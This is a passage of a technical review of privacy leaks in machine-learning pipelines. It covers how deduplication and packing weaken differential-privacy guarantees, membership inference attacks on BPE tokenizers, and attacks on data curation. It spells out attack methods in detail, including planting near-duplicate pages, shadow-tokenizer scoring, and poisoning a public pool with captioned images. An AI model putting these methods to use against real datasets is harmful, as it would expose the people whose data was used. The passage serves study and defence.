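Hu and colleagues expect p to be small in practice and, citing Lee and colleagues, note that near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But the bound depends on the largest cluster, which can be very large even when near-duplicates are a small share of the data. One sentence in C4, for example, recurs more than 61,000 times.

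### When an attacker plants the cluster

The bound holds only for a collection of datasets that the developer specifies in advance, such as all datasets whose clusters have at most ten members. An attacker who can add data can take the dataset outside that collection. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and give hub and spokes as their example. Adding the hub to a dataset that contains n spokes makes the deduplicator delete all n, so the sensitivity rises to n and the bound is no better than group privacy. With the 256 images from the audit, the formula for gradient descent would require more than 180 times the noise, which would leave very little for the model to learn.

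They reply that such datasets are pathological and rarely of practical interest, since nobody sensible would use a deduplicator that removes almost all the data. This is fair for a hospital analysing its own records, but it doesn't apply to the audit, where the planted images were a small part of the training set and deduplication left nearly everything else in place. Anyone who trains on the open web has to expect that some data will be made pathological on purpose.

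For such cases, Hu and colleagues turn to Propose-Test-Release, a method from the statistics of private data that lets an algorithm refuse to answer. They work it out for principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses records into fewer dimensions:

1. The developer proposes a limit that the data should satisfy, which in turn limits the sensitivity.
2. The algorithm counts how many records would have to change before the data broke the limit, and adds random noise to the count.
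3. If the noisy count is at most ln(2/δ)/ε, the algorithm returns nothing. Otherwise it preprocesses the data and trains.

The test uses an additional ε of privacy budget, and the guarantee holds for every dataset, including pathological ones. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the cutoff is about 12, so the dataset has to differ from any pathological one by at least about 12 records.

Hu and colleagues say that the same approach works for other preprocessing steps, but don't give the details for deduplication. Suppose the proposed limit is that no cluster has more than 50 members, and an attacker plants 256 spokes. If the target is present, the data already breaks the limit, so the count is 0. If the target is absent, adding it would break the limit, so the count is 1. Both are far below 12, so the algorithm almost always stops without training, whether or not the target is there. The attacker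 learns next to nothing about the target but can stop the training run with 256 web pages. Even without an attacker, an ordinary web corpus would probably fail the test, because clusters form around menus and licence notices. A developer could remove the offending records and try again, but that would add another step that depends on the data.

### Comparing the remedies

Accounting for the whole pipeline gives a true figure for privacy loss without requiring developers to change their tools. The figure can be low for steps that alter records only slightly, but for deduplication of web text it is likely to be so large that it guarantees no privacy.

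Another option is to make the preprocessing itself private. This suits PCA, whose output is a table of numbers that can tolerate some noise, but it can make the model less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared private PCA, ordinary PCA with its extra privacy loss accounted for, and no PCA, all at the same overall epsilon, on 1,000 synthetic records with 6,000 dimensions each. Ordinary PCA gave the most accurate model and private PCA the least. Deduplication is harder to make private because its output is the records themselves, and noise can't be added to a web page in the same way. A private deduplicator would have to randomize its deletions enough that one record could not visibly trigger 256 of them. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Debenedetti and colleagues propose a design for one.

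The developer could also learn the preprocessing from public data. For deduplication, this might mean comparing each new page only with a fixed reference collection, such as an old web crawl, and deleting the page if it matches. Whether a page is kept then depends only on that page and the reference collection. Each record produces at most one record after this step, so DP-SGD's guarantee carries over unchanged and the planted spokes have no effect. However, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose text is in the reference collection. Text repeated only within the new data also stays repeated, so a leaked letter that ten sites copied last month would still appear ten times.

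Private training gives the letter very little protection if all ten copies stay in the data. If ε = 1 for a single record, group privacy gives ε = 10 for the letter. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, partly for this reason. Deduplicating in the usual way protects the letter but lets an attacker undermine the guarantee with planted copies, while skipping deduplication prevents that attack but leaves the most widely copied texts exposed.

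For web text, the reference collection seems the best of these options because it is the only one that keeps epsilon small when an attacker plants data. It would also catch much of the boilerplate that makes up the largest clusters. The developer would still have to tell people that the stated epsilon applies to one copy of their text.

### What private language models guarantee

*VaultGemma* states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, defined after the developers have sampled documents into the training mixture and packed them into sequences. The protection for a single sequence is strong, since an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can correctly identify it as a member at most 0.74% of the time.

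The guarantee covers individual sequences, which do not necessarily correspond to documents or people. Packing can put several short documents into one sequence or split a long one across many. The developers also sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case and fewer than three times for most sources. If the same sequence occurs more than once as a result, the guarantee treats each occurrence as a separate unit. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the general group-privacy formula gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 0.00002, which does not limit an attacker's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the whole training run behaves like Gaussian noise, the limit would be about 22%, roughly thirty times the limit for a single occurrence.

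The guarantee also excludes every step before packing. VaultGemma uses the same 13 trillion tokens and the same filters as Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. These filters remove some personal information, unsafe text, and material that overlaps with evaluation tests. The model also shares a tokenizer with Google's other models, and *VaultGemma* describes that tokenizer as non-private. The report describes no deduplication step. If Google deduplicated the Gemma 2 data, the stated epsilon does not cover the effect of one page on another at that stage.

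Packing may have the same weakness. If a pipeline joins documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, adding a forty-word page shifts every later cut and so changes a long run of sequences. *VaultGemma* avoids the issue by defining two datasets as neighbours if blanking out a single finished sequence in one gives the other. That definition is legitimate, but it protects a sequence in the training file, while the chess club would ask about a page on the web.

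The developers tested for memorization by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training reproduced some samples. This is good evidence that private training prevents the model from reproducing its training data. The test doesn't cover the side channel, in which an attacker looks for the absence of planted text and doesn't need the model to reproduce the target.

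Later work on private language models also protects small units. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The protected unit was a 512-token sequence, so a long article counts as several records. An article already in the model's pretraining data would have no protection, so they tested the model on articles written after that data was collected.

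*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts and states that a person who contributes k prompts has only group privacy. It recommends that anyone working with confidential material account for privacy per user.

Findings by Ramesh and colleagues suggest that deduplication could also make privately trained models learn fewer facts. In their experiments, a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data, and at strict privacy settings it failed to learn even facts that recurred more often. On articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims generated by the ordinary fine-tuned model were correct, compared with 31.6% for the model trained at ε = 8. Deduplication removes some of this repetition. It would keep separate articles that mention the same fact, but when only one article mentions a fact, it would remove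 the extra copies of that article.

Nobody appears to have repeated the deduplication audit on a language model. Existing audits of language models might not detect the problem, because they find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made test records that are especially easy to detect by ending ordinary text with a token very unlikely to follow it. In a model fine-tuned without differential privacy, these records raised the true-positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With private fine-tuning at a stated epsilon of 4, the audit could show only that the true value was at least about 1. If an earlier step had raised the true value to 8, an audit that underestimates leakage this much could easily have returned a figure under 4 and reassured the developer. To test deduplication,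 an auditor has to plant near-duplicates before the deduplicator runs, as Debenedetti and colleagues did. Panda and colleagues added their test records directly to the fine-tuning data, so their audit covers only the training step.

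## Membership tests on tokenizers trained for the purpose

Differentially private training begins after the developer has built the tokenizer, so its guarantee doesn't cover what the vocabulary reveals. Many developers publish their vocabularies so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can use a vocabulary to infer whether a particular website was in the tokenizer's training text. They trained their own tokenizers for the test because the training text of commercial ones is secret. On the largest tokenizer, their best attack identified 34.6% of the websites in the training text at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack works because a rare string can enter the vocabulary if one website repeats it often enough.

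### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Suppose the training text consists of "chess" four times, "chest" three times, "the" twice and "cheap" once. After splitting the text into words, a step that *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) calls pretokenization, BPE makes these merges:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "chess" is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 10 | he | c, he, s, s |
| 2 | c + he | 8 | che | che, s, s |
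| 3 | che + s | 7 | ches | ches, s |
| 4 | ches + s | 4 | chess | chess |

If the developer stops after four merges, "chess" is a token and "chest" is not, so the tokenizer cuts "chest" into "ches" and "t".

Adding a page that contains "chest" twice leaves the first three merges the same, but "ches" is then followed by "t" five times and by "s" only four times. The last place in the vocabulary therefore goes to "chest" instead of "chess". Anyone who knew the rest of the text could tell from the vocabulary that the extra page was there.

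### When one website decides

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, describe this effect with a simple model. A string becomes a token if its total count in the training text reaches a threshold, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a website uses a string 200 times:

| Occurrences elsewhere | Total with the site | Token without the site? | Token with the site? |
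|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | No | No |
| 900 | 1,100 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 5,200 | Yes | Yes |

The site affects whether the string enters the vocabulary only when the string occurs between 800 and 999 times elsewhere. A more common string enters with or without the site, so its presence doesn't show whether the site was in the training data.

An attacker doesn't know how often a string appears in the rest of the training data, but can use shadow tokenizers to estimate the probability that it becomes a token. If a string becomes a token in 60% of tokenizers trained with the site and 5% of those trained without it, finding it in the target vocabulary multiplies the odds of membership by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42. Jain and colleagues show that, under their model, the best test sums the logarithms of these ratios over all the site's strings.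 The largest terms come from strings that are frequent on the site and rare elsewhere.

The model treats each string separately, but real tokens compete for a fixed number of places, as "chess" and "chest" did. Jain and colleagues therefore present the model as an explanation of where the signal comes from and don't claim that their attack is optimal.

### The benchmark

In work presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, Tong and colleagues took 1,681,296 pages from 4,133 websites in C4, or about 400 pages per site. They trained each target tokenizer on a random half of the sites. The tokenizers had vocabularies of 80,000 to 200,000 tokens, the upper end matching OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, and compressed text about as well as commercial ones.

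Splitting the sites at random avoids the differences in date and style that make many membership tests on language models hard to interpret. As a control, which such tests often lack, the team trained a classifier to separate members from non-members using only the words on the sites. Its AUC was 0.513, close to guessing. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model for a test like this, but a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens took about a minute and a half to train.

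Three of the team's five attacks performed poorly. Comparing the target's merge order with that of shadow tokenizers gave an AUC just under 0.5 at every vocabulary size. Measuring how well the tokenizer compressed the site's text gave about 0.51. Estimating the chance that each rare token came from the site, then combining the estimates, gave at most 0.57.

### Vocabulary Overlap and Frequency Estimation

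Vocabulary Overlap, the strongest of the five attacks, looks for tokens that depend on the target site:

1. The attacker trains shadow tokenizers on random samples of similar data, with and without the site. Tong and colleagues used 96.
2. The attacker discards every token that occurs in both groups of shadow vocabularies, since such tokens can appear whether or not the site is there.
3. The attacker removes the same tokens from the target vocabulary, and computes the Jaccard similarity between what is left of it and what is left of each shadow vocabulary.
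4. The score is ½ + (average similarity to the "with" group) / 2 − (average similarity to the "without" group) / 2.
5. If the score passes a cutoff, the attacker concludes that the site was in the training text.

For example, suppose the target vocabulary has four tokens left, A, B, C and D. A shadow tokenizer trained with the site has A, B and E. The two vocabularies share two of five distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.4. A shadow tokenizer trained without the site has only F, so its similarity to the target is 0. If these were the averages, the score would be 0.5 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.7.

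The attack needs many shadow tokenizers because a string near the threshold becomes a token in some samples and not in others. Its accuracy kept improving up to about 112 shadow tokenizers. Training 96 of them took 2.25 hours, and testing all 4,133 sites against the largest vocabulary took another 3.4 hours.

Frequency Estimation needs only one shadow tokenizer. For each token in the target vocabulary, the attacker computes

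(the site's share of the token's occurrences) × (−log of the token's frequency)

and scores the site by its highest result. The attacker measures the share by counting the token on the site and in a sample of similar data. The token's frequency in the real training text is hidden, but its place in the merge order gives an estimate, because BPE merges frequent pairs first. Tong and colleagues found that, after roughly the first 9,800 tokens, the frequency of the i-th token is about proportional to 1/i^α. The shadow tokenizer supplies α, which is about 2.76 for a vocabulary of 200,000.

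With these values, the second factor is about 16.2 for the token at position 150,000 and 10.6 for the one at position 20,000. If the site supplies 90% of the first token's occurrences and 1% of the second's, their scores are 14.5 and 0.1. The second factor only doubles between the start of this range and the end of the vocabulary, so the score depends mostly on the site's share. The attack tested all the sites against the largest vocabulary in 26 minutes.

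### The rare-token score

Jain and colleagues measure how much of a site's text the tokenizer covers with rare tokens. They call a token rare if it occurs in at most K of the shadow vocabularies, and compute

(number of rare tokens in the site's text) / (number of all tokens in the site's text)

Suppose the target tokenizer splits a site's text into 50,000 tokens, of which 100 are rare, giving a score of 0.2%. An unusual site might score highly with any tokenizer, so the attacker also computes the site's score under shadow tokenizers trained without it. If those scores average 0.05%, the difference of 0.15 percentage points is the evidence of membership.

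The full attack combines the rare-token share with the average rarity of the site's tokens and the rarity of its rarest token. It puts the three measures on a common scale and gives them weights of 3 for the rare-token share with K = 1, 1 for average rarity and 0.5 for the rarest token. The strongest version used 20 shadow tokenizers.

| Vocabulary size | Frequency Estimation: AUC | Vocabulary Overlap: AUC | Rare-token score: AUC | Vocabulary Overlap: true positives at 1% false positives | Rare-token score: true positives at 1% false positives |
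|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.610 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 110,000 | 0.645 | 0.718 | 0.788 | 28.8% | 25.6% |
| 140,000 | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 170,000 | 0.707 | 0.761 | 0.848 | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| 200,000 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The rare-token score has a higher AUC than Vocabulary Overlap at every vocabulary size, but for the three smaller vocabularies it is weaker at low false-positive rates. Jain and colleagues explain that confident identifications depend on nearly unique tokens, which are scarce in a small vocabulary. Even at 200,000 tokens, where its AUC is 0.10 higher, the rare-token attack identifies only two percentage points more of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the improvement is in ranking sites that neither attack could flag with confidence.

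The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark and compared their results with Tong and colleagues' published figures. To check that the two set-ups matched, they reproduced only the compression attack, which gave an AUC of 0.515 against the published 0.507. This check is weak, because an attack that is close to guessing would score about the same on almost any set-up. Differences in set-up alone could explain a gap of 0.02 or 0.03, but probably not one of 0.10.

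Half of the sites in the benchmark were members. If only 1% of candidate sites were in the training text, Vocabulary Overlap at its best would flag about 35 members and 99 non-members in every 10,000 sites.

### Larger vocabularies, larger sites and more text

All three attacks improve as the vocabulary grows. BPE has to accept less frequent strings to fill a larger vocabulary, so more of its entries depend on text from a single site. Developers have been moving to larger vocabularies because these compress text better, so Tong and colleagues expect the leak to grow.

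Larger sites are also easier to detect. With 200,000 tokens, Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 0.747 for sites with fewer than 400 pages and 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200. It identified 62.5% of the larger sites at a false-positive rate of 1%, although this group appears to have had only about 80 members, judging by the published percentages.

These results concern whole websites. Our chess club's forty-word page gives its secretary's name once, and a single mention could hardly ever change a merge. But a single document is detectable if it repeats something unique. Tong and colleagues inserted a made-up five-letter string 40 times into one document, and both of their main attacks identified such documents without error. An author could plant such a string, as with the copyright traps that Shilov and colleagues tested on language models.

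The attacker also needs data similar to the tokenizer's training text. In one test, Tong and colleagues trained the target tokenizer on the Pile and gave the attacker only C4. Vocabulary Overlap still had an AUC of 0.757, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell to 21%. The attacks also worked on tokenizers built with the unigram method, an alternative to BPE, with AUCs of about 0.76. Jain and colleagues tested only BPE and C4.

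The amount of training text may matter more than its source. Each target tokenizer was trained on about 840,000 pages, and Jain and colleagues found that about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens in the largest vocabulary occurred fewer than 256 times. A site with 400 pages can easily supply a large share of so few occurrences. If a developer used a hundred times as much similar text, a string would need roughly a hundred times as many occurrences to become a token, and few sites could determine whether it did. Nobody has published a test at that scale.

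However, developers don't necessarily train the tokenizer on so much text. *SuperBPE* (2025), which introduces a BPE variant whose tokens can span several words, used a 10-gigabyte sample of a much larger corpus, after finding that using more than about 10 megabytes did not affect compression. A small sample keeps the threshold low but leaves out most sites. A negative result from the tokenizer is therefore weak evidence that a site was missing from the language model's training data.

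### Defences

The simplest defence is to delete tokens that occurred fewer than a set number of times in the training text. With a minimum of 64, the AUC of Vocabulary Overlap on the largest vocabulary fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and its true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 34.6% to 26.5%. The deletion also reduced compression, which Tong and colleagues measured as average bytes of text per token, by between 0.5% and 1.1% on their four benchmarks of English, code, multilingual problems and science questions. Lower compression means longer sequences and more computation for the same text. The loss was small, but the defence weakened the attack only slightly, and the AUC was still 0.797 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages.

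Jain and colleagues tested the same defence against an attacker who knows about it. Some of their results seem to show that it helps the attacker:

| Vocabulary size before deletion | AUC with no defence | AUC with a minimum count of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.823 |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.860 |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.877 |

The attacks in the two columns were tuned differently. Jain and colleagues used one fixed set of weights for every vocabulary size without the defence, but with it they chose new weights using some of the sites and tested the attack on the others. The fixed weights rely heavily on nearly unique tokens, which suits a large vocabulary better than a small one. This would explain why refitting raised the AUC by 0.07 at 80,000 tokens and hardly at all at 200,000. To measure the effect of the defence alone, they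 would have to refit the weights for the undefended tokenizers too.

The defence did work against the most confident identifications. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the refitted attack found only 13% to 16% of members, compared with 22% to 31% for the older Vocabulary Overlap attack under the same defence. An attacker who wants few false positives would therefore do better with Vocabulary Overlap.

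Jain and colleagues then adapted their attack to several defences on vocabularies of 200,000 tokens:

| Defence | AUC of the best adapted attack | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 64 | 0.761 | 0.5% to 1.1% fewer bytes per token, in Tong and colleagues' test |
| Minimum count of 256 | 0.591 | About 115,000 tokens deleted |
| Deleting the tokens that give members away | 0.694 | 0.27% fewer bytes per token |
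| Randomizing merges | 0.710 to 0.712 | Not measured |
| Limiting each site's contribution | 0.725 | 1.2% fewer bytes per token at 12,000 tokens |

Only the minimum count of 256 brings the attack near to guessing, and it deletes more than half of the vocabulary.

Deleting the tokens that reveal members cut the AUC from 0.822 to 0.548 for an attacker who didn't adapt. But the deletion also makes a member site's text split into more tokens than before, which Jain and colleagues call a fragmentation footprint. An attack based on how the site's text compresses reached an AUC of 0.694.

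With randomized merges, BPE no longer always picks the most frequent pair. In the version that Tong and colleagues tested, it picks a pair with count n with probability proportional to e^(λn), so a smaller λ means more randomness. A good value for λ is hard to find. At λ = 0.1, a site that adds 200 occurrences of a pair multiplies the odds of that pair being picked by e²⁰, or almost 500 million, so the randomness doesn't hide the site's effect. At λ = 0.001, the site multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but a pair with 1,000 more occurrences than another is only 2.7 times as likely to be picked, so BPE wastes many merges on rare pairs. Tong and colleagues found that privacy improved significantly only when compression became much worse. They based the method on a standard tool of differential privacy but don't claim a guarantee for it, since one site can contain many copies of a pair.

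Limiting each site's contribution addresses the cause of the leak more directly. With a limit of 1, the attack's AUC was 0.523 for a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens and 0.725 for one of 200,000. The AUC probably rose because the limit makes a string's count roughly equal to the number of sites that use it, and the benchmark's tokenizers learned from only about 2,000 sites. To fill 200,000 places, BPE had to include strings found on very few sites, so a single site could still determine whether a string entered the vocabulary. This defence might work much better on a corpus with millions of sites, but Jain and colleagues didn't test that.

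### Deduplicating before tokenizer training

Repeated text can put odd strings into a vocabulary. When the developers of *BLOOM* (2022), an open multilingual model, trained an early tokenizer on text with duplicates, they found whole web addresses among its tokens, so they removed duplicated lines and retrained it. The SuperBPE team found an academic paper repeated 2,224 times inside a single document, and traced tokens such as "chunk-based processing" to such documents. They shortened the longest documents and urged others to pay particular attention to deduplication.

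Neither Tong and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report a comparison with and without deduplication, so its effect on membership tests is unknown. It probably depends on what the deduplication removes. A site's name in the footer of 400 pages counts 400 times, and removing duplicated lines would reduce that to one. Whole-page deduplication would keep the footers, because the pages differ. Neither method would affect the count of a rare word that the site uses in 400 different sentences. Deduplication also lowers the counts of strings elsewhere in the data, which could lower the threshold for a merge and make such a word more likely to decide one.

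If one domain mirrors another, both contain the same rare strings, and the vocabulary may look the same whichever one the developer used. The benchmark treats each domain as a separate site, so it could count one as a member and its mirror as a non-member. Liu and colleagues showed that near-copies badly distort the results of membership tests on language models, but nobody has measured this effect for tokenizers. A researcher could measure it in a few hours by deduplicating the benchmark's pages and retraining all 96 shadow tokenizers.

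### Private tokenizers

Researchers have built tokenizers with differential privacy, though not to stop these attacks. Hoory, Feder and colleagues (2021) built one for clinical notes in *Learning and Evaluating a Differentially Private Pre-trained Language Model*, using WordPiece, a relative of BPE. They divided the notes into examples of 256 words and counted each word at most once per example. To hide how often each word occurs, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 200 to every total. They then dropped every word whose noisy count was below 982.5, which hides whether a very rare word occurs at all, and ran WordPiece on the rest. The tokenizer had a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.517 and a vocabulary of 20,855 tokens instead of 29,157.

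The same method would work for BPE, which needs only a list of words and their counts, as in the example with "chess" and "chest".

In *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022) applied a similar method to C4 with a unigram tokenizer. At ε = 0.17, the method dropped 88.6% of the distinct words, yet the language model's pretraining accuracy rose from 56.4% to 69.1%. They suggest that the cutoff removed misspellings and fragments that had been producing poor tokens. However, accuracy is hard to compare across tokenizers because the models predict different units. After fine-tuning on standard language tasks, the average scores were 88.2 with the ordinary tokenizer and 89.1 with the private one, a difference within the margin of error.

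Both guarantees protect single examples, but the attacks target whole sites. If each page of a 400-page site is one example, then by group privacy ε = 0.17 for each page becomes ε = 68 for the site, which is no meaningful guarantee.

The method could protect whole sites if the developer counted each word once per site. Under Hoory and colleagues' formulas, protecting sites with up to 10,000 distinct words at the same ε would require noise with a standard deviation of 1,250 and a cutoff of about 6,600 sites. No word could pass that cutoff in a benchmark of 4,133 sites. In a corpus with millions of sites, common words would pass easily, but names and jargon confined to one site would not. Jain and colleagues list private tokenizer training among the defences they did not test.

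Another approach avoids counting private text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for models that learn from text on people's devices without collecting it. The method starts with a tokenizer trained on Wikipedia and trains a language model privately on users' text. It then generates text from that model, trains a new tokenizer on the generated text, adjusts the model to fit the new tokenizer and continues training. The new tokenizer depends on users' text only through the private model, so it does not increase epsilon. In experiments with small models, a tokenizer trained on public text raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 20% compared with one trained directly on users' text. With the new method, perplexity was within 1% of the level reached by training the tokenizer directly on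 users' text.

A web-scale developer could use either approach, but Ponomareva and colleagues observe that work on private language models often overlooks the tokenizer. *VaultGemma* describes a non-private tokenizer with 256,000 entries, more than any that Tong and colleagues or Jain and colleagues tested.

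## Experiments on data selection and federated learning

Data selection can leak information about records that the model never trains on, whereas the text used to build a tokenizer usually trains the model too. Suppose a hospital wants a model that recognizes skin conditions but has only a thousand photographs, all confidential. It can search a public collection for the images most like its own and train only on those. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with two common ways of selecting images, the model can still leak information about the private images. A partly simulated attack on the finished model identified up to 21.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

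### What a selection score reveals

Data selection of this kind, also called curation, gives every public item a score and keeps the items that score best. The simpler of the two methods compares embeddings. A public image's score is its cosine similarity to the nearest private image:

score(x) = the largest value of cos(x, t) over all private images t

Suppose an attacker has copies of three photographs, A, B and C, and wants to know which of them the hospital used. One public image has a similarity of 0.9 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.6 to C. Its score answers part of the question:

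| Score of the public image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Used | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.8 | Not used | Used | Unknown |
| 0.6 | Not used | Not used | Used |

Only B could have produced a score of 0.8, and A must be absent because it would have raised the score to 0.9. C doesn't affect this score, so the attacker has to find another public image that is closer to C than to A or B. Real scores have many decimal places, so two photographs rarely produce the same one.

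The other method, TRAK, estimates how much training on a public item would help the model with the private ones. It compares the item's gradient with the gradient of each private item and averages the results. When there are many private items, each one has little effect on the average. If the hospital's set contains 1,000 other photographs with an average similarity of 0.7, adding A raises the average by only 0.0002. The attacker doesn't know exactly which other photographs are in the set. If their similarities typically vary by 0.1, this uncertainty shifts the average by about 0.003, which is enough to hide A.

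Averaging hides individual items much less in a small set. As the set grows, one item's effect on the average falls in proportion to the set's size, but the uncertainty from the other items falls only in proportion to the square root of that size. An item in a set of 100 therefore stands out ten times as clearly as one in a set of 10,000.

### From scores to the finished model

Wahdany and colleagues used a public pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web. They took private images from six datasets: three of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10), one of food, one of satellite images (RESISC45) and one of tissue samples (PatchCamelyon). The attacker knew the pool, the scoring method and a list of candidate images, but not which candidates the developer had used. The team attacked the pipeline at three stages, each giving the attacker less information than the one before.

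At the first stage, the attacker has the scores, which some developers publish. For nearest-neighbour scoring, the attack repeats the reasoning about A, B and C for every image in the pool. The candidate whose similarity matches the score gains a vote, and every candidate with a higher similarity loses one. The attack worked as well as an ideal attack that uses all the information in the scores.

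Even an ideal attack can't identify a private image that is not the nearest one to any public image. 34% of the STL-10 images and 98% of the tissue samples were safe for this reason. Little on the web resembles a tissue sample, so a few of the samples are probably nearest to almost everything in the pool. The other images are still exposed, and deleting them doesn't help, because different images then become the nearest.

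At the second stage, the attacker has only the list of selected images, as when a developer releases a curated dataset. The attacker first assumes that the developer used every candidate, runs the selection and compares the result with the real list. If the attacker's run selects a public image that the developer did not, the candidate nearest to that image loses a vote. If it misses one that the developer selected, the nearest candidate gains a vote. The attacker drops candidates with negative totals and repeats the process, usually about ten times. With nearest-neighbour scoring, this method recovered every private image that influenced the scores.

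At the third stage, the attacker can only query the finished model, and has to plant images in the public pool beforehand. The tested models learn to match images with captions, but nearest-neighbour scoring ignores the captions. The attacker can therefore publish an image that closely resembles one private photograph with the caption "ratatouille". If the photograph is in the private set, the planted image gets a high score, the developer selects it, and the model learns to associate that kind of image with ratatouille. The planted image also has to be unlike every other candidate, or a different private photograph could get it selected.

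Wahdany and colleagues report that this attack on nearest-neighbour scoring had its highest true-positive rate, 21.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, on a set of 100 satellite images. Training a model for each trial would have taken too much computation, so they first confirmed that five planted images leave a detectable trace in a model trained on up to a million images. They then scored the attack by checking whether the developer's procedure selected the planted images.

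The 21.4% figure therefore assumes that an attacker can tell from the model, without error, which planted images it trained on, and a real attack would likely identify fewer. The trace became more variable as the training set grew, and the models made at least ten passes over their data. The check also used five planted images at once, but the scoring chose one best match for each private image, and a single image would probably leave a weaker trace.

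### When averaging protects

How much TRAK leaks depends on the size of the private set. On large sets, attacks on its scores had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, but on a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack identified 100% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the attack on the finished model, small sets were more exposed under TRAK than under nearest-neighbour scoring. Small sets matter most, since a hospital with plenty of data has less need for public images.

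It is less clear how many candidates are needed for averaging to protect them. Wahdany and colleagues describe sets of fewer than 5,000 as highly vulnerable. But in one of their tests, with almost 24,000 CIFAR-10 candidates, an attack on the scores still had an AUC of 0.94. The attack treated the scores as a system of equations and solved for the candidates that best explained them.

The number of equations may explain why this worked. TRAK computes all 12.8 million scores from one average gradient, which the team compressed to 32,768 numbers, so the scores give the attacker at most 32,768 independent equations. That is enough to solve for 24,000 unknowns but not for 50,000. Compressing the gradients further would leave the attacker with fewer equations, and the team did find that attacks weakened when the gradients had too few dimensions.

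### Adding noise to the selection

Wahdany and colleagues also built differentially private versions of the selection methods. For nearest-neighbour scoring, they added noise to every similarity before taking the largest. For TRAK, they clipped the private gradients and added noise to their average. They tried a third method, which compares each public image with the average embedding of the private set. The table shows the true-positive rate for attacks on the scores, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 candidates, at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would give a true-positive rate of 1%.

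| Stated epsilon | Nearest neighbour | Average embedding | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Replacing the nearest neighbour with an average nearly eliminated the leak before the team added any noise. The embeddings have only 768 dimensions, too few to solve for 1,000 candidates, whereas TRAK's 32,768 are more than enough.

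At an epsilon of 100, the privacy guarantee allows almost any leak, so the low rates measured there reflect only how one attack performed. That attacker had prepared on scores without noise, and one who prepared for the noise might do better.

Another weakness of the guarantee for the nearest-neighbour version is that the team's formula sets the noise for a single score, but the method produces a score for every image in the pool. If the noise is independent for each score, the privacy losses add up, and an attacker could combine many scores to cancel much of the noise. The two averaging methods avoid this problem because they add noise once, to the average, and compute every score from the noisy average.

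Wahdany and colleagues leave measuring the loss in model quality to future work, but it is probably large for the nearest-neighbour version. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.97, while the similarities can only range from −1 to 1, so the selection would be close to random. The version that uses the average embedding needs only a thousandth as much noise in each dimension, because one image in 1,000 barely changes the average. However, a hospital with photographs of two very different conditions would get public images that resemble the average of the two and may not resemble either one.

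### Selecting text

All of these experiments used images. Wahdany and colleagues cite methods for selecting text but do not test them, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published membership attack on text selection.

The quality classifiers in web pipelines are probably poor targets. A classifier learns from all its example texts together, so its score is more like an average than a nearest-neighbour score. Developers also tend to use large public collections as examples, so the examples are often not secret. The risk is greater when an organization uses private text to guide selection, such as a bank that looks for public pages resembling its customers' emails. If the bank scores each page by its nearest email, the reasoning about A, B and C applies unchanged, since it depends only on the similarities.

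An attack on the finished model would be harder with text than with images. The image attack relied on captions that the scoring ignored, but every word the embedding network processes can affect a page's score. The attacker would have to add a distinctive phrase without changing the embedding much. However, many embedding networks process only the beginning of a long page, so the attacker could put the phrase further down. The language model would then have to learn the phrase in one or two passes, which is also an obstacle for the deduplication attack on text.

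The first two stages would take little compute to test because they don't require training a model. A researcher could embed a few million open web pages, use invented emails as the private set, and run the voting attack on the scores.
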